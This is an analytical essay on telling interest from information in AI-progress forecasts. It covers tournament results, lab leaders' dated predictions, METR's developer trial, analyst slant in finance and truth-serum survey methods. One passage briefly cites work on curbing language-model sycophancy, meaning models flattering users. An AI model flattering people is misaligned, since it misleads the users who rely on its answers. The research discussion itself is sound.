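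Sorting makes a good forecasting record harder to interpret. People who joined a lab because they expected fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast, even if they know nothing that others don't. Since 2022, AI has mostly advanced faster than experts expected, so forecasts of fast progress would look good in hindsight whether they came from self-interest, sorting or private evidence. Cases where progress was slow are more useful for telling these explanations apart.

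### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics.

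By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant for accuracy.

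Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

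| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four came from a single surge in the ability of language models, so together they probably count for closer to one or two independent results.

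The experts' success on AI may not have come from better information, since their forecasts on the climate questions were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

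In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only in the field where progress was fast. Specialists may tend to expect a lot of their own subject, whether because they are enthusiastic about it, because optimists are more likely to enter it, or because they have a stake in it. Two climate measures and four AI results are too few to settle this, and the institute's summary doesn't compare experts by employer, so it can't show whether lab staff did better than academics.

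Participants' short-term accuracy also had close to zero correlation with their long-term estimates of various catastrophic risks. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

Experts were still underestimating AI in 2026. In LEAP's spring survey, panellists forecast results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR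 published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Anthropic's staff presumably knew more than the panel about what Mythos could do, and such private evidence would have improved a forecast for the end of 2026. It would have helped less with the panel's next question, which was when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 more doublings, and one new model had just produced a whole doubling.

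### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

One LEAP question required panellists to decide how far to trust a lab leader. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation, chose seven famous unsolved problems and set aside $1 million for the solution of each, according to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2025. LEAP then asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another.

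| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |

All the categories of expert gave similar answers, so the question can't show whether industry staff knew more than academics. But panellists disagreed about whether to trust Demis Hassabis's hint that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. Some put the hint down to self-interest. In January 2025 he had said people would see the result within a year or a year and a half. Journalists later reported that the problem was Navier–Stokes, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that a team of 20 had been working on it discreetly for three years.

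According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, one expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no product to sell and had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium Prize Problems. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work at all.

Mayland, who also helped write the LEAP paper, described his reasoning in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". His forecast of 40 percent for 2030 was about twice the median forecast of the experts and that of the other superforecasters. He thought the others might have paid less attention to the statement, or never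 seen it.

### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community verified it the next day. AI also produced part of a solution to a third problem, in quantum physics, as MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* describes.

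Hassabis's eighteen months ended in July 2026, so on a strict reading he missed by about two months, and the proof came from OpenAI instead of DeepMind. The typical expert was much further off. If the median probability rose steadily from 20 percent at the end of 2030 to 60 percent at the end of 2040, it would reach 50 percent in mid-2038. That date includes the Clay institute's slow process of recognising a solution. If that process takes two to seven years, the median expert expected the proof itself between about 2031 and 2036, five to ten years too late.

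People who discounted Hassabis because of his interests were therefore further from the truth than those who believed him. He had a reason to sound confident, but he also knew about a project that outsiders didn't. His case is good evidence that a lab leader's hint can contain real information. The president of the Clay institute, who had no obvious financial reason to play AI down, was proved wrong within fifteen months.

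But Hassabis was partly describing a plan. A lab leader can assign people and computing power to a famous problem, and Scientific American reported that AI companies had "fixated" on mathematics for over a year before the September proof. Lab leaders don't have that advantage in predicting when AGI will arrive, which no company can schedule, or how fast other businesses will adopt AI.

### Has AI officially solved one?

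LEAP's question resolves as "yes" if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution found by AI, or by humans who testify to substantial AI assistance. The assistance counts only if a majority of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI. Without a credible report from the institute, the question resolves as "no".

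This leaves open whether the institute has to award the prize or only say that someone has found a solution. To win the prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mayland assumed that LEAP's question required all of this. An AI solution would then count by the end of 2027 only if it had been published by the end of 2025, so he put the chance for 2027 at only 2 percent. Many of the panellists with low forecasts made the same point.

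On that reading the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026. The September proof can't qualify before September 2028. The institute has moved slowly before. It announced the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, although Grigori Perelman had posted his proof in 2002 and 2003.

On a looser reading, the answer could already be "yes". Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, though in late November it still listed both that problem and the Riemann hypothesis as "active". In early December it called the Riemann proof historic but said a computer's check wasn't enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million*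 (2026).

The scores depend heavily on which of these readings is used. Under the squared-error rule, the median expert's 10 percent for 2027 gets a penalty of 0.81 if the answer is "yes" and 0.01 if it is "no". For Mayland's 2 percent, the penalties are 0.96 and 0.0004, respectively. Because of the waiting period, someone who was certain in 2025 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years could still have answered 2 percent. A low forecast for 2027 is therefore weak evidence of what the forecaster thought AI could do.

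The forecasts for 2030 are a fairer test, since a proof published by the end of 2028 could qualify in time. If the institute awards a prize in time and the specialists agree about the AI's role, Mayland's 40 percent forecast will have a squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the median expert's 20 percent.

The specialists may disagree about the September proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that mathematicians and AI models produced OpenAI's paper together. People also did much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine traces it to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found signs that the related Euler equations can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster credits the key ideas behind the proof to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

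Scientific American added that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but that some might call the result a loophole because many experts imagine a version without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge answered that objection in November with an AI-assisted proof that needs no force.

### Lab leaders' dated forecasts

Hassabis's hint was one of many public predictions by lab leaders. Some well-known ones had a deadline or a rough time frame.

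| Speaker and date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | True |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI could seem like a well-educated person in two or three years | Broadly true, though he specified no test |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI might surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
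| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Partly true: coding agents spread, but most companies' output changed little |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium Prize result within 12 to 18 months | About two months late, and from another lab |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Missed for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
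| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |

Critics most often quote Amodei's forecast about code. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The 90 percent forecast was therefore due between June and September 2025, and he stated it more confidently than the forecast for all code.

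Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was wrong about the software industry as a whole. That October, Google, which has good reason to advertise its AI, said AI generated nearly half of its new code. Amodei said the same month that his prediction was "absolutely true" inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the claim at the time and doubted that it held even at Anthropic. But by the end of 2025, the engineer who leads Anthropic's coding tool said AI wrote all of his own contributions to it.

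The error favored a company selling coding tools, as the interest explanation predicts. Amodei could also have been sincere and generalized too much from what he saw at his own company, one of the world's most enthusiastic users of AI. If so, we should trust lab leaders more about what AI can do in their own offices than about how quickly other people will use it.

None of the resolved forecasts in the table was too cautious. That fits the interest explanation, but it would also happen if optimists were more likely to end up running labs. Amodei's record allows a small comparison of forecasts made with and without a financial stake in AI. In 2013, when he had no stake, he guessed that machines would match human vision in perhaps 10 to 20 years. Two years later they matched people on a standard image-sorting test, though not at seeing in general. He was too cautious then and too bold once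 he had a stake, but by that time he had also seen AI beat his expectations.

### Picking only the hits or only the misses

Selective quotation can make lab leaders look wise or foolish. If a chief executive makes ten independent forecasts, each with a 20 percent chance of coming true, there is an 89 percent chance that admirers will have at least one striking success to quote, and critics will almost certainly have a failure.

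A failed forecast can be used against sceptics too. Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun's forecast was badly wrong, but that doesn't show that his other doubts about language models are mistaken.

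Early forecasts can also be proved wrong long before late ones can be proved right. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 has already failed, while someone who says that AGI won't come before 2045 can't be proved right for almost twenty years. If we count only failed deadlines, people with early dates will look worse until AGI arrives, and then everyone with a later date will be wrong at once.

Words such as "may" and "might" also make it harder to count which forecasts came true. Agents mostly didn't change companies' output in 2025, which makes Altman's forecast a mistake if he meant there was a 90 percent chance that they would, but hardly one if he meant 40 percent. This vagueness lets a speaker claim credit for a success and avoid blame for a failure.

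A fair record needs a list of every forecast, drawn up before the outcomes are known, with a probability and a test for each. Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts comes closer to this than a list of famous quotations does. It found lab leaders a little too optimistic and most other people too pessimistic. But lab leaders choose what to predict in public, so even a careful scorer can assess only the forecasts they wanted publicized.

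### METR's trial with software developers

Forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction even when they don't share an interest. For its 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, METR asked economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves to predict how AI tools would affect the time tasks took.

| Who forecast | Expected change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
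| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The programmers, looking back | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the effect may have been slight. But every group had wrongly predicted a speedup. Tasks with AI took almost twice as long as the economists had predicted (1.19 divided by 0.61).

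The machine-learning experts didn't predict a bigger gain than the economists, most of whom have no stake in praising coding tools. This is evidence against the idea that working in AI makes people exaggerate what it can do. Both groups had probably heard the same impressive reports and seen the same benchmark scores, few of which described experts working on large projects they already knew well. So before we blame the employer for a lab employee's overly optimistic forecast, we need to know how far outsiders missed in the same direction.

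Direct experience helped only a little. The programmers, who knew their own work best, made the smallest error, but they barely changed their minds after finishing the tasks.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, when the best models were much weaker than today's. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

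METR thought these figures probably understated the gain. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and AI presumably helped most on those tasks. Others had become unwilling to take part at all.

The experts' forecasts of early 2025 may therefore have been less wrong about the tools of 2026 than about the ones METR was testing. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found progress running at about twice its earlier pace, but it measured how fast the company's models were improving rather than how fast individual programmers worked. METR decided to redesign the trial because the programmers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it.

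## How surveys and tournaments can separate interest from information

When AI advances quickly, a well-informed insider, a natural optimist and an employee who exaggerates can all have good forecasting records. To tell them apart, researchers need to collect forecasts under conditions that vary one influence at a time.

### One gap with three causes

Suppose researchers ask how likely it is that AI will do all of a frontier lab's research by 2032. Outside experts say 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. People who now work at labs would have said 33 percent, or odds of 1 to 2, before they joined. What they see at work doubles those odds to 1 to 1, so they privately believe 50 percent, but in public they say 65 percent.

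| Who is answering | Chance | Odds | Step in percentage points | Step in doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20% | 1 to 4 | – | – |
| Future lab staff, before joining | 33% | 1 to 2 | 13 (sorting) | 1 |
| Lab staff, in private | 50% | 1 to 1 | 17 (private evidence) | 1 |
| Lab staff, in public | 65% | 1.86 to 1 | 15 (slant) | 0.89 |
| Whole gap | | | 45 | 2.89 |

Comparing lab staff's public statements with outsiders' answers reveals the 45-point gap but not its cause. The same gap would appear if lab staff privately agreed with outsiders and exaggerated by 45 points, or if they were completely honest and had seen better evidence.

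Percentage points are also a poor unit for dividing up the gap, because evidence multiplies a person's odds under Bayes' rule, and the resulting change in percentage points depends on where the person started. The labs' evidence moved their staff by 17 points, from 33 to 50 percent. Outsiders who saw the same evidence and found it equally convincing would move by only 13 points, from 20 to 33 percent.

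Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds. Outsiders are at −2, future lab staff at −1, lab staff in private at 0 and lab staff in public at 0.89. The size of each step doesn't depend on the order, and the steps add up to 2.89. Sorting and private evidence each account for about 35 percent of the gap, and slant for about 31 percent.

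Researchers who use this method should average people's log-odds instead of their percentages. If one expert says 2 percent and another says 50 percent, the ordinary average is 26 percent, but averaging the log-odds gives 12.5 percent. An answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so the survey would have to limit answers to a range such as 1 to 99 percent.

### What each design would isolate

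Each of the following designs would pick out a different part of the gap.

| Design | What researchers compare | Answers in the example | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public against confidential answers | Two answers from the same lab staff | 65% and 50% | Slant |
| Random disclosure | Outsiders who see lab evidence and outsiders who don't | 33% and 20% | Private evidence |
| Forecasts before a job change | Future lab staff and people who stay outside | 33% and 20% | Sorting |
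| Forecasts after a job change | The same people before and after joining | 33% and 50% | Private evidence plus workplace influence |
| Questions about rivals | Staff of two competing labs | 65% and 35% | Slant towards one's own employer, counted twice |
| Outside evaluators | The same evaluators before and after a visit | 20% and 33% | Private evidence |

Researchers could ask lab staff for two forecasts, one to publish under their names and one to keep confidential. The comparison works only if staff trust the promise of secrecy and answer the same question both times. Someone who has just said 65 percent for publication may repeat it to seem consistent, so half the participants should give their confidential answer first. The design also doesn't detect bias in people who have convinced themselves of a convenient belief, since they will give the same answer both times.

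In a random disclosure experiment, a lab would give internal evidence to a random half of a group of outsiders, while the other half read public material of the same length. Because assignment is random, the two halves should differ only in what they read. An independent group should choose the documents, since the lab could pick flattering ones. Outsiders may also distrust the evidence. If distrust means that it multiplies their odds by only 1.4 instead of 2, the researchers will underestimate the effect of private evidence and attribute the rest of the gap to sorting. And some of what lab staff know, such as how it feels to work with a model for months, won't fit in a document.

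To measure how joining an AI lab changes people's forecasts, researchers would need forecasts made well before those people look for work, because applicants may already be adopting the lab's views. They would also need forecasts from similar people who didn't move, since everyone sees new public evidence in the meantime. If public news raises everyone's odds by half a doubling and the odds given by new lab staff rise by one and a half doublings in total, the job accounts for one doubling, which could come from private evidence or persuasive colleagues. Forecasts from people who leave labs can help measure slant, though many keep their shares or remain under confidentiality agreements, and some leave because their views have already changed.

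Staff at rival labs A and B both gain if investors think AI is advancing fast, so their answers about AGI may share the same slant. But their interests are opposed on the question of which lab will have the better model next year. Suppose both groups privately think lab A has a 50 percent chance. If A's staff exaggerate as much as in the example, they will say 65 percent, and if B's staff exaggerate equally in the other direction, they will say 35 percent. The odds implied by these answers differ by 1.79 doublings, twice the slant of either group.

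Staff at an AI lab may rate its prospects more highly than outsiders do because they are biased, but they also know more about its next model, and some joined because they thought it was ahead. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking about many labs over several quarters, because inside knowledge should sometimes make staff less optimistic about their employer, while bias should always favour it. This design can't detect exaggeration that the labs share, which matters most for timelines.

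**Outside evaluators.** METR's weeks at Anthropic are the closest anyone has come to this design. Evaluators can ask for more records when something looks odd, which the reader of a prepared document can't do. For a visit to be a proper test, the evaluators would have to record their forecasts beforehand, and the team would have to include sceptics. Evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their conclusions. Only a few people can take part, so one persuasive team member could affect the whole result.

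The designs are most useful together. Suppose lab staff sincerely put the probability at 65 percent because they own shares. Their public and confidential answers will agree, so the test for slant will find nothing. But their odds will have doubled 1.89 times since they joined, while random disclosure shows that the labs' evidence accounts for only one doubling. The remaining 0.89 must have come from something else about the job, such as the shares or confident colleagues.

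### Stock analysts with two audiences

Finance researchers have already made something like the comparison of public and confidential answers. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, studied the analysts who advise investors on which stocks to buy. Many work for banks that also earn money by helping the companies they cover sell shares. Analysts' recommendations are known for their optimism, and fewer than 5 percent are to sell. The analysts may be slanting their advice to win business, or they may sincerely think too well of the companies they chose to cover.

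Stock analysts typically publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings per share. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors follow recommendations literally, while large investors discount them and respond to changes in the earnings forecast. An analyst who wants small investors to buy therefore gains much more from inflating the recommendation than from inflating the forecast. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic can be expected to be too positive in both.

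The data covered about 2,500 companies from 1994 to 2002. An analyst counted as affiliated with a company if the analyst's bank had helped the company go public in the previous five years or sell further shares in the previous two. Among companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for other analysts. But the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower on average.

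Malmendier and Shanthikumar then compared each analyst's recommendation for a stock with the same analyst's forecast for it. When affiliated analysts were more positive than their peers in a recommendation, they tended to be more negative in the forecast. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The contrast remained among analysts who had ties to some of the companies they covered but not others. Sorting can't easily explain that result, because the same people behaved differently depending on whether their bank had ties to the company.

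Affiliated analysts also waited 68 days longer than others to downgrade a stock, but only 8 days longer to upgrade one. Their earnings forecasts were no more accurate, despite their better access to the companies. Insiders may therefore have private evidence that doesn't make what they publish more accurate.

The earnings forecasts didn't purely reflect what analysts believed either. Company managers like to announce profits that beat expectations, so they press analysts to lower their forecasts shortly before the announcement. Affiliated analysts seem to have complied, so the gap between their recommendations and their forecasts reflects both inflated recommendations and lowered forecasts. The same could happen in a survey of lab staff. An engineer who talks up AI to investors may play it down to a researcher whose report regulators will read, and the difference between her two statements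 would then overstate how much she exaggerates in public.

The test could also miss a modest amount of exaggeration, because analysts who truly like a company will tend to be positive about it in both places. A positive relationship therefore doesn't prove honesty, although a negative one is strong evidence of slant.

Analysts' slant was fairly stable. Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured it by how much more positive each recommendation was than the analyst's forecast. On one of their two measures, analysts who had slanted their advice on one stock had a 70 percent chance of slanting their next recommendation on a different stock, compared with 32 percent for analysts who hadn't. On the other measure, the figures were 79 and 67 percent. If lab staff are similar, researchers would learn more from following individuals over time than from labelling the whole profession.

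The journal version, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014), again found that slant was common and linked it to analysts' incentives. Later work suggests that employers reward the practice. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Xing and Li, 2019) found that analysts who combined high recommendations with low forecasts were less accurate but more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion in the following year.

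Researchers can also look at what people do instead of what they say. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, found cases where analysts publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to them sold it. Those managers were more likely to vote for the same analysts in industry awards, apparently in return for a private tip. Among the recommended stocks, the ones these managers bought later outperformed the ones they sold. A similar test for AI might be whether lab staff sell their shares when they can, although an employee may sell for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

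### Why paying for accuracy doesn't solve the problem

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs, but it may be very small. Under the squared-error rule, someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance but reports 65 percent adds (0.65 − 0.50)², or 0.0225, to her expected penalty. If LEAP's organisers made an expert's whole $167 survey fee depend on this score, the exaggeration would cost her less than $4 on average.

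The engineer in the earlier example, who owned $2 million of shares, gained $20 from an optimistic interview. A survey would have to put about $890 at stake to make honesty more profitable for her. For the founder who gained $50 million, it would have to put $2.2 billion at stake. In a confidential survey, neither gains anything by exaggerating, so even a small prize can encourage careful answers. Prizes are therefore useful where people already have little incentive to slant their answers, but no survey could afford a prize large enough to make founders' public statements honest.

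The theory also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected winnings. A forecaster who dislikes risk can limit her worst loss by moving her answer towards 50 percent. Others care about what happens after the survey. A safety-funded researcher may hope that early dates will lead to regulation, and an engineer may fear that they will. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He notes that these methods assume respondents don't care how the organisers use their answers, and that people who do care, such as political advisers, need different incentives.

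Questions about the distant future pose a further problem because nobody can score them soon. At 5 percent interest, a prize of $167 paid in 2050 is worth only about $52 today. Prizes also distort forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecaster who expects to collect only if civilisation survives does best by putting the chance of collapse at zero, whatever she believes.

One partial remedy is to score a random selection of answers. If settling a question about a lab's internal research speed required an expensive audit, the organisers could audit one lab in ten and pay participants for their forecasts about that lab. Lehmann explains that honest forecasting would still be the best strategy as long as there was some chance of a check. However, the incentive would be only a tenth as strong.

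For questions that the panel itself has to settle, LEAP's organisers will probably reward honesty with a method that compares panellists' answers with one another, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They didn't settle any questions this way in the first three waves, and they were still running experiments to choose a method.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The best-known method of this kind is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

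The method relies on a person's own opinion being a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 60 or 20 percent of experts privately expect rapid AI progress, and considers the two equally likely. An expert who expects rapid progress herself has evidence for the higher figure. She should give it a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, and so predict that, on average, 50 percent of experts expect rapid progress. An expert who doubts it should predict 33 percent.

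The score for an answer is the logarithm of the share of people who gave it divided by the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. If 60 percent of the experts expect rapid progress and all answer honestly, the geometric mean of their predictions is 42.5 percent. Saying "rapid" then earns ln(60/42.5), or 0.34. The table gives the scores in both worlds and the average that each kind of expert should expect.

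| Answer | Score if 60% expect rapid progress | Score if 20% do | Expected score for a believer | Expected score for a doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rapid" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Not rapid" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth, even though nobody knows yet whether progress will be rapid. They receive a separate payment for accurately predicting other people's answers.

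The truth serum measures whether people sincerely hold an opinion but can't show whether the opinion is right. If the whole industry is sincerely too optimistic, the method will reward optimistic answers. It might therefore help detect slant in a survey, but it wouldn't separate private evidence from sorting.

Sorting may even make Prelec's method fail, because his proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have seen since. In the example, people who join labs start with higher odds than outsiders. Lehmann reports that public data from forecasting studies often show respondents with very different starting beliefs, and that no study has reported checking the assumption.

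Two more weaknesses of the truth serum are especially relevant to AI. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the serum to stop language models from flattering their users, restates Prelec's finding that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero in two cases. The first is when people already know how common each opinion is, which surveys like LEAP publish. The second is when people give the same answer for different reasons, as LEAP's panellists often do.

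The original version of the truth serum needs many respondents. With only three, some starting beliefs make it better for respondents to answer dishonestly. Answers also have to fall into categories, so a question about the year of AGI would need ranges such as "before 2035".

### What happened when people tried it

Lehmann concludes that organisations shouldn't use such methods yet, because the evidence for them is sparse and weak. Most are too complicated to explain, and incentives can't work on people who don't understand them.

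Respondents can also cheat together. One experiment tested a related method called peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports match others'. Online workers played many rounds and quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest.

Most studies of the truth serum have tested only the effect of telling respondents that honest answers would earn them the most money, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44 percent of their earnings. People asked hypothetically said they would donate 77 percent, but those who were also given the message about honesty said 47 percent.

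The message did less well in a vote on whether a group should donate to a public good. Forty percent voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and 66 percent for a hypothetical one that came with the message. The message affected only women and people with little experience of such studies. Lehmann suspects it may not work on panels of experienced men. In LEAP's first wave, 78 percent of the experts were men, with an average of 12 years in their field.

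The message may also be untrue, since honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. AI experts are more likely than most respondents to look up the proof, and they might then distrust the rest of the survey.

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide people into groups and pay each group according to how close its median answer is to another group's median. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of this with 1,284 people, whom they recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. The first group had no reward for accuracy, the second was scored against real outcomes, and the third earned more for predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The third group was almost as accurate as the second and spent as much time on the task.

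The people in the third group had good reason to think that the superforecasters knew more than they did, but lab staff would have good reason to think that they knew more than outsiders. Suppose a lab employee privately believes 50 percent. If organisers scored her on how well she predicted the median of a group of outsiders, and that median was 20 percent, she would do best to say 20 and keep her evidence to herself. If they scored her against other lab staff, she would do best to guess what those colleagues will say, which may just be the company's public 65 percent. Lehmann also warns that the method may discourage experts from sharing private information.

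LEAP's disputed question about how many panellists will report rapid progress has the same drawback, because it also rewards people for predicting what others will say.

### A study that could be done now

A good study would therefore ask people for their own probabilities, score the near-term answers against real outcomes and compare conditions to detect slant. LEAP would suit this study well, and its panel is still running. By the tenth wave in 2026, its forecasters had moved on to AI's possible benefits, such as longer lives, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. But the panel would need many more lab staff and a new group of people who haven't yet chosen an employer.

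| Group | People | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of at least three frontier labs | 100 | Measure slant and loyalty to an employer |
| Academics | 140 | Provide a baseline and react to lab evidence |
| Safety-funded researchers | 70 | Test whether safety funding predicts forecasts, and react to lab evidence |
| Senior scientists at companies that are betting against language models | 70 | Test whether rival interests predict forecasts, and react to lab evidence |
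| Machine-learning PhD students and postdocs near the end of their contracts | 400 | Measure sorting before they take jobs |

The sample sizes needed depend on how widely experts disagree. As a rough guide, the middle half of experts answering LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems ranged from 10 to 50 percent for 2030 and from 30 to 81 percent for 2040, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 doublings of the odds. With that spread, a 5 percent significance threshold and 80 percent power, a survey of 140 academics and 70 safety-funded researchers could detect a true difference of one doubling of the odds, such as 20 versus 33 percent.

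Comparing each person's private and public answers takes fewer participants, because their general optimism cancels out. If the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, which is a guess that a pilot study should check, 71 lab staff could reveal a slant of half a doubling. That is equivalent to answering 50 percent in private and 59 percent in public. LEAP lost 23 percent of its experts after the first survey and another 4 percent after the second. At that rate, about 74 of 100 lab staff would remain, slightly more than the 71 needed.

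The 280 academics, safety-funded researchers and industry sceptics would take part in the disclosure experiment. They would make a forecast, read either the labs' evidence or public material, and forecast again in the same sitting, so that nobody could drop out between the two forecasts. With 140 people in each group and the same guess of 1.5 doublings, the experiment could detect an effect of half a doubling.

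If one in eight of the students and postdocs took a job at a frontier lab, the researchers could detect sorting of about one doubling by comparing the earlier forecasts of those 50 with those of the other 350. The students would have to answer at least a year before they finish, and again a year after they start work. To keep them from tailoring their answers to future employers, the researchers would have to promise that no lab will ever see an individual's forecast.

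Some of the new study's questions should have answers within 18 months, such as the longest software task that AI can complete on METR's time-horizon benchmark. Others should cover which of several named labs will have the highest score on a public index of AI capabilities at the end of each half-year, which would test whether respondents favor their employer. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked only indirectly about AI speeding up AI research, so the new study should cover it directly with METR's pilot question on the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. It should also include a question about the date of AGI under one written definition, although nobody can score the answers soon.

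Lab staff would answer the acceleration and AGI questions twice, once in confidence and once for publication with their name and employer. The second set of answers has to actually be published, because people who suspect that it is only a test have no reason to slant their answers. Some will refuse to publish. The researchers should report how many refuse and what those people said in confidence, since the most cautious staff may be those whose private views differ most from their company's.

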